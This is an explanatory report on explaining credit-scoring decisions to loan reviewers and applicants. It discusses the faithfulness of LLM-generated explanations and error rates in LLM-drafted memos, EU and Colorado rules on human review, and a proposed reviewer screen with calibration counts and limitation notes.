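In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewording with inference on Lending Club loans. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 24 inputs, then tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 loans.

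In the "translation" test, the language models received the inputs already ranked by importance. They made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in the name of an input about delinquencies. But they only had to copy the list in order. The outputs contained no sentences, directions or sizes, so this result is little evidence about the kind of error that phi-2 made.

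In the other test, the language models received the application and the predicted probability and had to name the four most important inputs themselves. The table shows the average share of these four inputs that matched the computed ranking, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

| | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
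|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match 16.7% on average. No answer matched all four inputs for either credit model without examples, but 21 of 3,000 did with examples.

Geng and colleagues suggest that the examples helped more with logistic regression because its coefficients are the same for every applicant. Two examples can show part of that pattern, whereas in XGBoost the effect of one input depends on the others. They also suggest that XGBoost's leading factors match general credit knowledge more closely, which would explain the higher scores without examples.

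The way the correct answers were computed may matter too. For logistic regression, each coefficient was multiplied by the applicant's value, which amounts to a baseline of zero. Depending on how the inputs were scaled, an input could rank highly even when the applicant's value was ordinary. Some inputs were also near-duplicates. An answer of "loan grade" counted as wrong if the computed list had "loan sub-grade" instead, so the scores probably understate how sensible the answers were.

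The main difficulty is that the prompt lacks the necessary information, and better language models won't fix that. Suppose two lenders' models both give an applicant a 15% probability of default, one mainly because of missed payments and the other mainly because of card use. The application and the score are the same, so a language model can't tell which reason belongs to which lender. It would need to run the credit model, as the chat assistants in the earlier loan experiment could. A US lender that put guessed reasons in a refusal notice could easily break the rule that reasons must describe the factors actually scored.

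### A faithful sentence and an invented cause

The lender from the $12,000 example has another applicant, with 50% card utilisation, two missed payments and nine years in the same job. The lender's formula gives this applicant a 15.4% probability of default, compared with 4.7% for the baseline applicant, who has 30% utilisation, no missed payments and five years in the job. The computed attributions, in log-odds, are +1.2 for missed payments, +0.3 for utilisation and −0.2 for employment.

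A faithful sentence would be: "Compared with the baseline applicant, two missed payments raised the estimated risk most (+1.2), 50% card utilisation raised it less (+0.3), and nine years with one employer lowered it slightly (−0.2)."

A more fluent explanation might be, "Mounting card debt has left the applicant struggling to keep up with repayments, and long service with one employer only partly offsets the strain."

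The fluent sentence has the right factors and directions, but a single utilisation figure can't show that debt is mounting, and nothing in the file links the debt to the missed payments. The applicant may have missed them because the bank cancelled a direct debit by mistake, but a reviewer who reads that the applicant is struggling has less reason to ask why the payments were missed.

An automatic check can compare each sentence with the data:

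| Check | Condition for passing | Faithful sentence | Fluent sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | Every named factor is in the computed list, and the largest is named | Pass | Pass |
| Sign | Each stated direction matches the attribution | Pass | Pass |
| Size | Numbers match after rounding, and words such as "most" match the order | Pass | Pass ("only partly" fits −0.2 against +1.5) |
| Source | Every other claim about the applicant cites a field or document that supports it | Pass | Fail ("mounting", "struggling" and the link between them) |

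To run the first three checks, software has to turn the prose back into data. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts each factor's rank, sign and value from the text. The system compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch so that it can correct the text.

The extraction can also fail, so it needs its own test. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested its checker on narratives written from shuffled SHAP values, and the checker flagged all of them. A lender should also plant subtler errors, such as one reversed sign or an invented cause.

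The source check is the hardest to automate. Software can easily confirm that a cited field exists, but not that it supports the claim. A crude rule would reject causal phrases about the applicant, such as "because of" or "has left", unless a document in the file states the cause, but it would also block some true sentences. When a text fails a check, Pratama and Tseng recommend replacing it with a fixed template.

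With only three attributions, a template could have produced the faithful sentence. The wording would be stiff, but correctly written code would never reverse an attribution's sign. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite research in which lay readers preferred generated narratives to raw attributions. In several of the experiments above, though, people's opinions of an explanation poorly predicted how well they decided with it. For routine rewording, a template is the safer choice until a lender has evidence that its reviewers decide better with generated text.

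### CredWise

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype in which the language model cannot change the score or make the decision. An XGBoost model produces a probability of default, and a separate step calibrates it. SHAP computes how much each feature contributed to the model's output, a search tool finds relevant passages of the lending policy, and a database tool answers questions about the portfolio. The final summary presents these kinds of evidence separately.

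Calibration can greatly change the probability a reviewer sees. In the one complete case Tiwari presents, it lowered the probability from 90% to 61%. As the paper defines them, the SHAP contributions add up to the model's output before calibration, so a screen that shows them beside the 61% needs a label explaining that they refer to the uncalibrated output.

Tiwari tested the parts separately, using Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 for training and 2018 for the final test.

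| Part | Result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Brier score fell from 0.2157 to 0.1273 | Later years and other lenders |
| SHAP | Overall ranking of inputs almost the same in 2017 and 2018 | Stability for individual applicants |
| Policy search | Best method put the right section first for 26 of 28 questions | Other policy documents |
| Database questions | All six answered correctly | Unfamiliar or badly worded questions |
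| Choice of tool | Correct for 43 of 45 requests | Requests outside the prepared set |
| Complete summary | All required parts present for one applicant | Accuracy of the text, and its effect on reviewers |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower scores are better. Predicting the 2018 default rate of 15.75% for everyone would have scored 0.1327, and the calibrated model's score was only about 4% better. Of the borrowers it labelled as likely defaulters, 26% defaulted, so most explanations of that label would be about people who went on to repay, even if the explanations were faithful.

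Tiwari claims that separating the evidence prevents readers from mistaking generated text for model output or lending policy. The aim is sensible, but the paper reports no experiment with reviewers and no check of whether the generated sentences matched the evidence. CredWise provides evidence that its parts can be connected, but weaker evidence that its explanations are reliable or useful.

### Memoranda drafted from documents

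In business lending, generated text is more likely to appear in a credit memorandum. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes a gradual change in which a bank buys software to organise financial statements, and the software later starts drafting parts of the memo. The memo's readers may include a credit committee, a bank examiner, another lender that shares the loan, or a workout officer trying to understand the decision after a default. They want to know which risks mattered and why someone accepted them.

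An error in a memo can mislead all of these readers, and even a low error rate per statement leaves many memos with a mistake. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four systems write 1,440 investment memos about public companies. As with credit memos, the task was to summarise a company's results, prospects and risks from official documents. Software then compared 77,272 claims from the memos with the same documents.

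| System | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted by the documents | Memos with at least one such claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% |

If errors occurred independently, a memo with n claims and an error rate of p per claim would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 claims and a rate of 1.2%, that is 45%. The observed figures are lower because errors tended to cluster in the same memos, especially with Codex, whose faulty memos contained an average of three contradicted claims.

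About a third of Codex's contradicted claims were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. In lending, that mistake could lead a reviewer to count missing information against a borrower who had supplied it. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos also found operating cash flow confused with free cash flow, which is what remains after spending on buildings and equipment. A company with $5 million of operating cash flow and $4 million of such spending has $1 million left for loan payments.

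The true error rate could be higher. People confirmed 94% of a sample of the contradictions the software flagged, but the preprint still leaves blank the accuracy figures for claims marked as verified. The software also left 5% to 11% of claims unresolved, and these did not count as errors. Small businesses' accounts may be harder to read than the filings of large public companies.

A lender can reduce these risks by requiring a page reference for every figure and calculating ratios with ordinary code. The reviewer should write the recommendation and its reasons before reading a generated version. Otherwise, the memo may list reasons that the reviewer never considered.

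### What SR 26-2 covers

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's 2026 model risk guidance, discusses explanations only briefly. It mentions interpretability measures as one way for validators to assess a model's design when examining the underlying theory is less practical. It also notes that people who use a model's output benefit from understanding its limitations, which supports putting limitation notes on the reviewer's screen. It sets no standard for the reasons a reviewer should see.

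The guidance's two-sentence section on documentation suggests that good records help a bank keep operating smoothly, track recommendations and exceptions, and fix problems with its models. Elsewhere, the guidance describes documenting design choices and assumptions as part of validation. These records are about the model, and a lender could keep them all without recording why it refused a particular applicant.

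A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management practices should determine the controls for excluded tools. Non-generative AI remains in scope, so in a system like CredWise, the guidance would apply to the XGBoost model but not to the language model that writes the summary. It would not apply to a simple template either, because the guidance's definition of a model excludes rule-based software without a statistical basis.

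Despite this exclusion, generative AI is still subject to other law, including Regulation B. Regulators can act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies have promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative systems. Meanwhile, a bank has to set its own controls. It could start by keeping the supplied attributions, the generated text and the results of the checks together in the credit file.

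## Legal requirements for human review in Europe and Colorado

A US federal denial notice gives a refused applicant reasons, but no right to have a person reconsider the decision. European Union law grants that right in some cases, as will a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Suppose the first reviewer of the $12,000 application refused the loan without noticing that a missing card limit had raised the utilisation figure from 35% to 70% and changed the recommendation from approval to refusal. A second review would help this applicant only if someone found that error.

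### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the EU's highest court reads it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

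The SCHUFA judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. But it refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

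The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. In this case, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally doesn't know.

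The judgment doesn't define "strongly" or give a percentage. If a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, that is presumably "almost all", whereas refusing 700 probably isn't. The refusal rate is easy to calculate, but like any measure of agreement, it can't show whether reviewers considered each case carefully or routinely confirmed the result.

It is also unclear how far the judgment applies when a lender builds its own model, as in the $12,000 example. The lender then holds all the information, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise. The more obvious question is whether the reviewer is really involved. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 treat routine sign-off as automated decision-making. To count as involved, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The first reviewer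 in the example had the authority but probably didn't consider the relevant data.

### A meaningful explanation and trade secrets

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained what this phrase means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), also called Dun & Bradstreet Austria after the credit agency in the case. A mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough.

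The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough.

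The lender in the example therefore could not satisfy this duty by sending its log-odds formula, even though the formula describes the model completely. The lender could instead write: "We used a card utilisation of 70%. At 40%, our system would have recommended approval." The applicant, who knows they use 35% of their limit, would spot the error. Reasons that a language model guessed from the application and the score would not satisfy the duty, however sensible they sounded, because they wouldn't describe the procedure the lender actually applied.

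A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant gets to see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when it would endanger a trade secret.

This helps the applicant more than the reviewer. A loan officer at a bank that buys a bureau's score has no right under Article 15 to learn what went into that score. The bank would have to get that information through its contract with the bureau.

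The two judgments also leave a gap, because the right to an explanation of the logic is tied to automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If a lender's reviewers actually make the decisions, applicants may keep their ordinary right to see their data but lose the right to have the model explained.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's second Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) largely closes that gap for consumer loans. It applies from 20 November 2026 to most loans of up to €100,000 that aren't secured on a home. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data. The applicant in the example qualifies because a model scored the loan, whether or not the reviewer considered the application.

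The consumer can request human intervention from the lender, which has three parts:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to express a point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

When the lender refuses an application, it must inform the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and tell the consumer about the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. If the refusal resulted from checking a credit database, the lender must also give the consumer the result of that check and the details of the database. These rules do not require the lender to print the 70% figure in the refusal letter, but an explanation without it would hardly be clear.

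Two other parts of Article 18 affect the reviewer. The assessment must use relevant and accurate information, so the reviewer has a legal reason as well as a practical one to correct the card limit. The lender may also grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. To approve a loan after a negative assessment, a reviewer who sympathises with the applicant must first change the assessment, by correcting the utilisation figure or by recording why the missed payment during a hospital stay is a poor predictor of future repayment.

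Because the Directive takes effect through national law, applicants rely on their own country's version of it. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass their laws, and France did so with an ordinance in September 2025. The Directive sets no deadline for completing a review and doesn't require a different reviewer from the one who refused the loan. National legislators have limited room to add such requirements, because the Directive generally bars them from departing from the rules it harmonises. Guidance from national regulators may determine how a review works in practice.

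### What the AI Act asks of credit scoring

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that give the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, and help the deployer interpret its output |
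| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it |
| 26 | Deployer | Reviewers with the competence, training, authority and support they need; monitoring and logs; telling applicants that the system is in use |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

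Article 13 comes closest to requiring limitation notes. A provider that knows its model performs poorly for people with short credit histories would have to disclose this to the lender, where appropriate, in the instructions for use. A reviewer with such an applicant's file open might never see the warning there. Article 14 requires the system to enable reviewers to understand its limits, so a lender would be wise to show the warning on the reviewer's screen.

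Article 14 also requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what they do. The FCA warned its participants that the algorithm could make mistakes, yet most still accepted the refusal that ignored the applicant's income. A lender could meet the requirement with an annual training session without learning whether its reviewers catch errors.

These duties originally applied from 2 August 2026. An amending law that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses in the Act's list of high-risk purposes, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 86. The European Commission proposed postponing the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the duties for them, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But an applicant can use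 Article 86 only against a high-risk system, so it probably has little effect until the classification applies. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the Consumer Credit Directive does for many loans.

A simple scorecard may fall outside the Act, because non-binding guidelines that the Commission published in February 2025 exclude some uses of logistic regression from the definition of an AI system. A lender with a three-input formula could therefore argue that it has no duties under Articles 13 and 14. The Consumer Credit Directive would apply to the formula either way.

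### Colorado and the reviewer who agrees

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act replaced the state's broader 2024 AI law in May 2026. It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including loan decisions. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), from Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, points out that the Act has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews.

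The state's Department of Law proposed rules on 11 August and revised them on 6 October. Both versions of the test in the August draft presume material influence when a decision-maker reviews a person's score and the outcome is consistent with it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The company can rebut the presumption. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives an example from the October draft, in which a tool that scores candidates for promotion is presumed to influence the decision even if the manager interviews every candidate and reads their files.

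Colorado's presumption works quite differently from the SCHUFA judgment. If reviewers overturn 30 of every 100 recommended refusals, a European court might well find that the lender doesn't draw strongly on the score. In Colorado, the presumption would still apply to each of the other 70 refusals, because each one matches the score.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at a public hearing on 26 October disagreed about how to treat cases where a person and a machine independently reach the same result. Some wanted the test to depend on actual reliance, and others supported the presumption. Commenters also asked what evidence would prove independence. One candidate is a provisional decision that the reviewer records before the score appears, which the lender could also use to measure reliance.

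The Department adopted final rules in November 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says the rules clarify that a tool may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews its output. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and spell out when a company can decline a request for human review.

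Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, explains that after adoption the rules still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General and would become final 20 days after publication. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days from adoption to ask for an injunction. Under a court order, the Attorney General can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses have too little time. The Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that the promise isn't binding.

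### Reasons and corrections in the August draft

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the state approaches explanation and review. The adopted text may differ on some points.

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must disclose the specific principal reasons. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but "internal standards" would not. The company must also disclose any score it relied on, any inference about the person, and any fact that triggered automatic denial. A company that can't accurately explain the principal reasons doesn't comply. This requirement resembles the CFPB's view on complex models, which the agency withdrew in 2025.

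However, most of this detail is not required for an ordinary loan refusal. A lender that sends the federal denial notice within 30 days complies if it also tells applicants how to get information about the system and explains their Colorado rights. The stricter rules on reasons matter more when no federal notice is due, as in the draft's example of a bank that uses software to send a customer's card debt to collections.

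The right to see personal data helps the applicant in the example more. On request, the lender must provide the final score, the recommendation and every input about that person. The applicant would see a 14.8% probability of default, a recommendation to refuse, and 70% utilisation, and could then ask the lender to correct the utilisation figure.

The lender may ask for a card statement as proof. But under the draft, the applicant's word is enough if the lender got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it. Here the lender has a record of the $5,000 highest balance, but nothing to show that this was the card's limit. It would have to correct its records, run the decision process again and send the applicant the result. In this case, the new estimate would be 9.3% and a reviewer would look at the application again. The draft also asks lenders to suspend an adverse outcome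 during a correction "where possible". That makes sense for a closed account, but it's unclear how it would apply to a loan the lender never made.

Financial firms said at the October hearing that such duties could duplicate or conflict with the federal laws on credit notices and credit reports. A conflict is easy to imagine here, because correcting the lender's copy of a record doesn't correct the credit bureau's copy, which the next lender may use.

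### Colorado's independent reviewer

An applicant can also request "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. This review is for someone who accepts the data but thinks the model didn't account for something, such as the hospital stay. The Colorado Department of Law would require, whenever feasible, a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and doesn't report to the person who did. The reviewer needs training, knowledge of the subject, protection from retaliation and real authority to reverse the outcome. They must consider relevant primary evidence, which for this applicant might be a hospital letter and the card statement.

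The draft adds that automated decision-making technology "may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review". This could cause trouble because, on a strict reading, the second reviewer couldn't use the score or perhaps even an explanation of it. The evidence on such a ban is mixed. Explanations led participants in one online experiment to follow more wrong advice, but professional evaluators did better with an algorithm than alone.

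A strict reading is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which requires the reviewer's training to cover the information the system considered and allows a review to include correcting the system and running it again if it malfunctioned. A narrower reading would let the reviewer see what the model did but forbid the lender to have software conduct the review or recommend its result. That seems more workable, though the sentence doesn't contain that limit.

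Another provision treats a full reversal as an indication that the review was meaningful, but a careless reviewer can reverse more decisions than a careful one. Suppose 100 refused applicants request a review, and the lender was wrong about ten of them. A careful reviewer would reverse those ten refusals, while a careless one might reverse 50, including only five of the ten. The careless reviewer would then have five times as many reversals to show the Attorney General, although 45 of them would be mistakes. Participants at the hearing also asked whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome.

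### One refusal under four sets of rules

The table follows the $12,000 application through each regime, treating it as a euro loan in Europe. The Colorado row uses the August draft.

| Rules | What the applicant receives | What the reviewer must be able to see and do | What the lender must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the first reviewer's approval of the refusal was only a formality | An explanation of how their data led to the result; a chance to object to a person | Hear the objection and change the decision; the law doesn't list what the reviewer sees | Enough to demonstrate compliance, in no set form |
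| Consumer Credit Directive | Notice of the refusal, the automated processing and the right to human assessment; an explanation on request | Review the assessment and the decision; the law doesn't list what the reviewer sees | Its assessment procedures and the financial information it used |
| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Notice that the system is in use; on request, its role and the main elements of the decision | Understand the system's limits, interpret the score, and disregard or reverse it | Automatic logs, for at least six months or as financial rules require |
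| Colorado | The federal notice with added instructions; on request, the score and all inputs; correction and a second review | Consider primary evidence and reverse the outcome, without help from automated decision-making technology | Documentation for three years; evidence of independent judgment if it wants to rebut the presumption |

The three-year period comes from Mondaq's *What Colorado's proposed AI rules demand of the model behind your loan* (2026), a lawyer's overview of the August draft.

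### Review without the necessary information

The four regimes specify what the reviewer can do in far more detail than what information the reviewer must receive. The Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation for the consumer but not for the person who conducts the review, who could be the first reviewer looking at the same screen again. The AI Act requires reviewers to be able to interpret the output with the tools available but does not require anyone to test whether those tools help. Colorado's draft calls for primary evidence but leaves the reviewer to work out which evidence matters.

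In practice, these laws depend heavily on the applicant to find errors. An applicant can catch an error in the card limit because they know the limit and the reviewer doesn't. This is a good reason to give applicants the values that the model used as well as the names of the factors. But no applicant could notice some other faults, such as a model that underestimates risk at this lender or had few similar borrowers in its development data. Only the AI Act addresses those faults directly.

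Applicants also have no reason to contest a mistaken approval. The rights to review in the GDPR, the Directive and Colorado's law are for people who object to a decision, so they will rarely lead a reviewer to re-examine a bad loan before the lender pays out. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to all use of the system, including its recommendations to approve.

Suppose two lenders each appoint an independent, trained reviewer with full authority to reverse the $12,000 refusal. The first reviewer sees "card utilisation: 70%", while the second sees "balance $3,500; limit not reported; highest past balance of $5,000 used instead". If the applicant objects only that the missed payment happened during a hospital stay, the first reviewer has little reason to question the utilisation figure. None of the four regimes expressly requires lenders to show reviewers the detail that the second reviewer sees.

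## A complete decision record for one application

The laws let the lender decide most of what appears on the reviewer's screen. The screen proposed here is for the applicant with high card utilisation, a short credit history and a 21% probability of default. The applicant wants to borrow $9,000 over three years, and the lender recommends refusal when the probability of default is above 10%. The lender's model treats utilisation above 60% as high and a history under two years as short. It also counts missed payments, but this applicant has none. All the figures are invented.

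Each field is labelled with the basis for including it. "Law" means US, EU or Colorado rules require the lender to give, use or keep the information, though not necessarily to show it to the reviewer. "Experiment" means research gives at least indirect support for showing it. "Judgement" means the field, or its wording, is a design choice that seems sensible but needs testing.

### The screen

The reviewer first sees the file without the score.

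| Field | Sample text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Card data | Card A: balance $2,600, limit $3,000. Card B: balance $1,300, no limit on record. Utilisation: 78%. (Credit bureau, 2 March) | Law, experiment |
| Credit history | Oldest account: 10 months. Missed payments: none. (Credit bureau, 2 March) | Law |
| Income and rent | Income: $3,800 a month (payslips, January and February). Rent: on time for 30 months (letting agent's ledger, 1 March) | Judgement |
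| Missing or conflicting items | The bureau has no limit for card B, so the calculation uses its highest past balance, $2,000. The application form gives a limit of $2,200. | Judgement |

The reviewer asks for a card statement, which confirms the $2,200 limit. Utilisation falls from 78% to 75%, which the model still treats as high, so the estimate stays at 21%. The second part of the screen then opens.

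| Field | Sample text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, period and cutoff | 21% estimated chance of falling 90 days behind within 24 months. Cutoff: 10%. Recommendation: refuse. | Law, judgement |
| Similar scores | Of 240 past borrowers with estimates from 18% to 24%, 60 (25%) defaulted within 24 months. | Judgement |
| Factors against | Short history +9 points, high utilisation +7 points. Baseline: 5% risk, 30% utilisation, nine years' history, no missed payments. | Law, experiment (mixed results) |
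| Factors for | None compared with this baseline. The score already counts the clean payment record. | Judgement |
| Available data not used | Income, rent record. | Experiment (indirect) |
| Counterfactual | With card balances of $3,120 or less instead of $3,900, the estimate would be 9% and the recommendation would be approval. | Experiment (weak) |
| Limitation note | Few applicants with under 12 months' history were in the training data (310 of 62,000). | Law, judgement |
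| Versions | Model 4.2; calibration of January; explanation 1.3, fixed baseline. | Law, judgement |

The record includes the card balances and limits because a reviewer can check them quickly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A reviewer can divide $3,900 by $5,200 in seconds but can't check "+7 points" in their head, so that figure needs the rerun button suggested earlier.

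The "factors for" field lists no factors because the baseline applicant has no missed payments either, so a clean record does not count in the applicant's favor in the comparison. The field's second sentence is there to stop reviewers from counting the record twice.

Either 14 more months of credit history or $780 less card debt would reverse the recommendation for this applicant. The screen shows the debt reduction because the applicant might be able to make it now. But the model's risk estimate jumps from 9% to 21% as utilisation passes 60%, and real risk is unlikely to jump like that. The reviewer should treat the $780 as a fact about the model rather than about the applicant's real risk, and ask where the money would come from.

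There is no field for the model's confidence, because Cau and Spano found that it swayed people even when it was a poor guide.

The version field lets the lender reconstruct what the reviewer saw. For every review, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues logged the participant's background, the decision and stated confidence, the times, the case data, the model's prediction and the kind of Shapley value shown. A lender could copy that list and add the reviewer's first view and reasons. If it later changed the baseline, it could then check whether override rates had changed too.

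### A calibration statement from counts

The "similar scores" field compares the model's estimates with what happened to past borrowers. To produce it, the lender takes these steps.

1. Choose a band of estimates around the applicant's, here 18% to 24%.
2. Take every loan in the band that is at least 24 months old, the period that the probability covers. There are 240.
3. Count the defaults within 24 months. There are 60, so the observed rate is 60 / 240 = 25%.
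4. Average the model's original estimates for the same loans. The average is 21%, so the model expected about 50 defaults.
5. Calculate the uncertainty. An approximate 95% range is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), which gives 20% to 30%.

The range includes 21%, so the ten extra defaults could be due to chance. The borrowers in a narrower band would be more like this one, but there would be fewer of them. If only 70 loans had estimates from 20% to 22% and 17 of them defaulted, the range would be 14% to 34%.

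The age limit in step 2 matters because the measured default rate can depend on when the loans were issued. In Tiwari's Lending Club data, it fell from 23.1% for loans issued in 2017 to 15.8% for those issued in 2018. Part of that fall may come from the way he prepared the data, since he kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off, which would have excluded many of the newest loans. Actual default rates also vary from year to year, so the statement should give the dates of the loans.

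The counts are still necessary after the model is calibrated. Calibration left an average gap of 5.9 percentage points between Tiwari's estimated and observed default rates, which is a large error for a lender with a 10% cutoff.

This lender also has a problem with who is in the count. It recommends refusal above 10%, so each of the 240 borrowers got a loan only because a reviewer overrode the recommendation. Those reviewers presumably saw something favourable in the file. Applicants with this score in general may therefore default more often than 25%. A full statement, which could open when the reviewer clicks on the field, would be:

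"We made 240 loans in 2022 and 2023 to people with estimates from 18% to 24%. Of these, 60 (25%) defaulted within 24 months; the model's average estimate was 21%. Reviewers approved all 240 against the recommendation, so the default rate for all applicants in this range may be higher."

The lender should not state that "this applicant has a 25% chance of default", because the 240 borrowers differ from the applicant in ways the band doesn't account for. Only 18 of them had under 12 months of credit history. Seven of those 18 defaulted, a rate of 39%, but the uncertainty range is about 16% to 61%. The lender should show the count of 18 and leave out the percentage.

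### Limitation notes a reviewer can use

A useful note describes a condition that this file meets and that the reviewer can act on. The warning "AI may make mistakes" applies to every file, so it can't help a reviewer decide which ones to question.

| Useless note | Specific note | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI may make mistakes. | Few applicants with under 12 months' history were in the training data (310 of 62,000). This applicant has 10 months. | Rely less on the exact estimate; escalate before overriding |
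| Data may be incomplete. | Card B has no reported limit. The calculation used a past balance of $2,000. | Ask for a statement |
| The model does not consider everything. | The model does not use rent payments. | Read the letting agent's ledger |
| Explanations are approximate. | The +7 is a share of the gap from the baseline. It is not the fall in the estimate if utilisation were normal. | Rerun the model |
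| Conditions may change. | 40% of this year's applicants have high utilisation, compared with 25% in the training data. | Check recent default counts |

The last note is based on a real kind of problem. Tiwari used the Population Stability Index, which is zero when two distributions match, to compare each input's distribution in his training data with its distribution in later years. The index for card utilisation rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, the largest shift of any input he listed. The note gives the two percentages because a reviewer has little use for the index itself.

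A note should also give the direction of the likely error, if the lender knows it. "Estimates for self-employed applicants have been about three points too low" is more useful than "less reliable for self-employed applicants". For applicants with under 12 months of history, the lender does not know the direction, so the note should not hint at one. A reviewer who reads "few such applicants" may assume the model is too harsh.

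The software should show a note only when the file meets the note's condition, and probably no more than three notes at once. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people assign to language models in decisions, cites alert fatigue among physicians as a risk of prompts meant to make people think. A warning on every loan would soon cause the same problem. General warnings can go in the reviewers' training.

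### The reviewer's instructions

The order matters because the score can influence how a reviewer reads the rest of the file.

1. **Check the data.** Compare each flagged item with a document. Correct any error and rerun the model before going on.
2. **Record a first view.** Choose approve, refuse or unsure, and give the main reason in one line.
3. **Read the score and explanation.** Start with the cutoff, the baseline and the limitation notes. To see the effect of a change, rerun the model; do not subtract shares.
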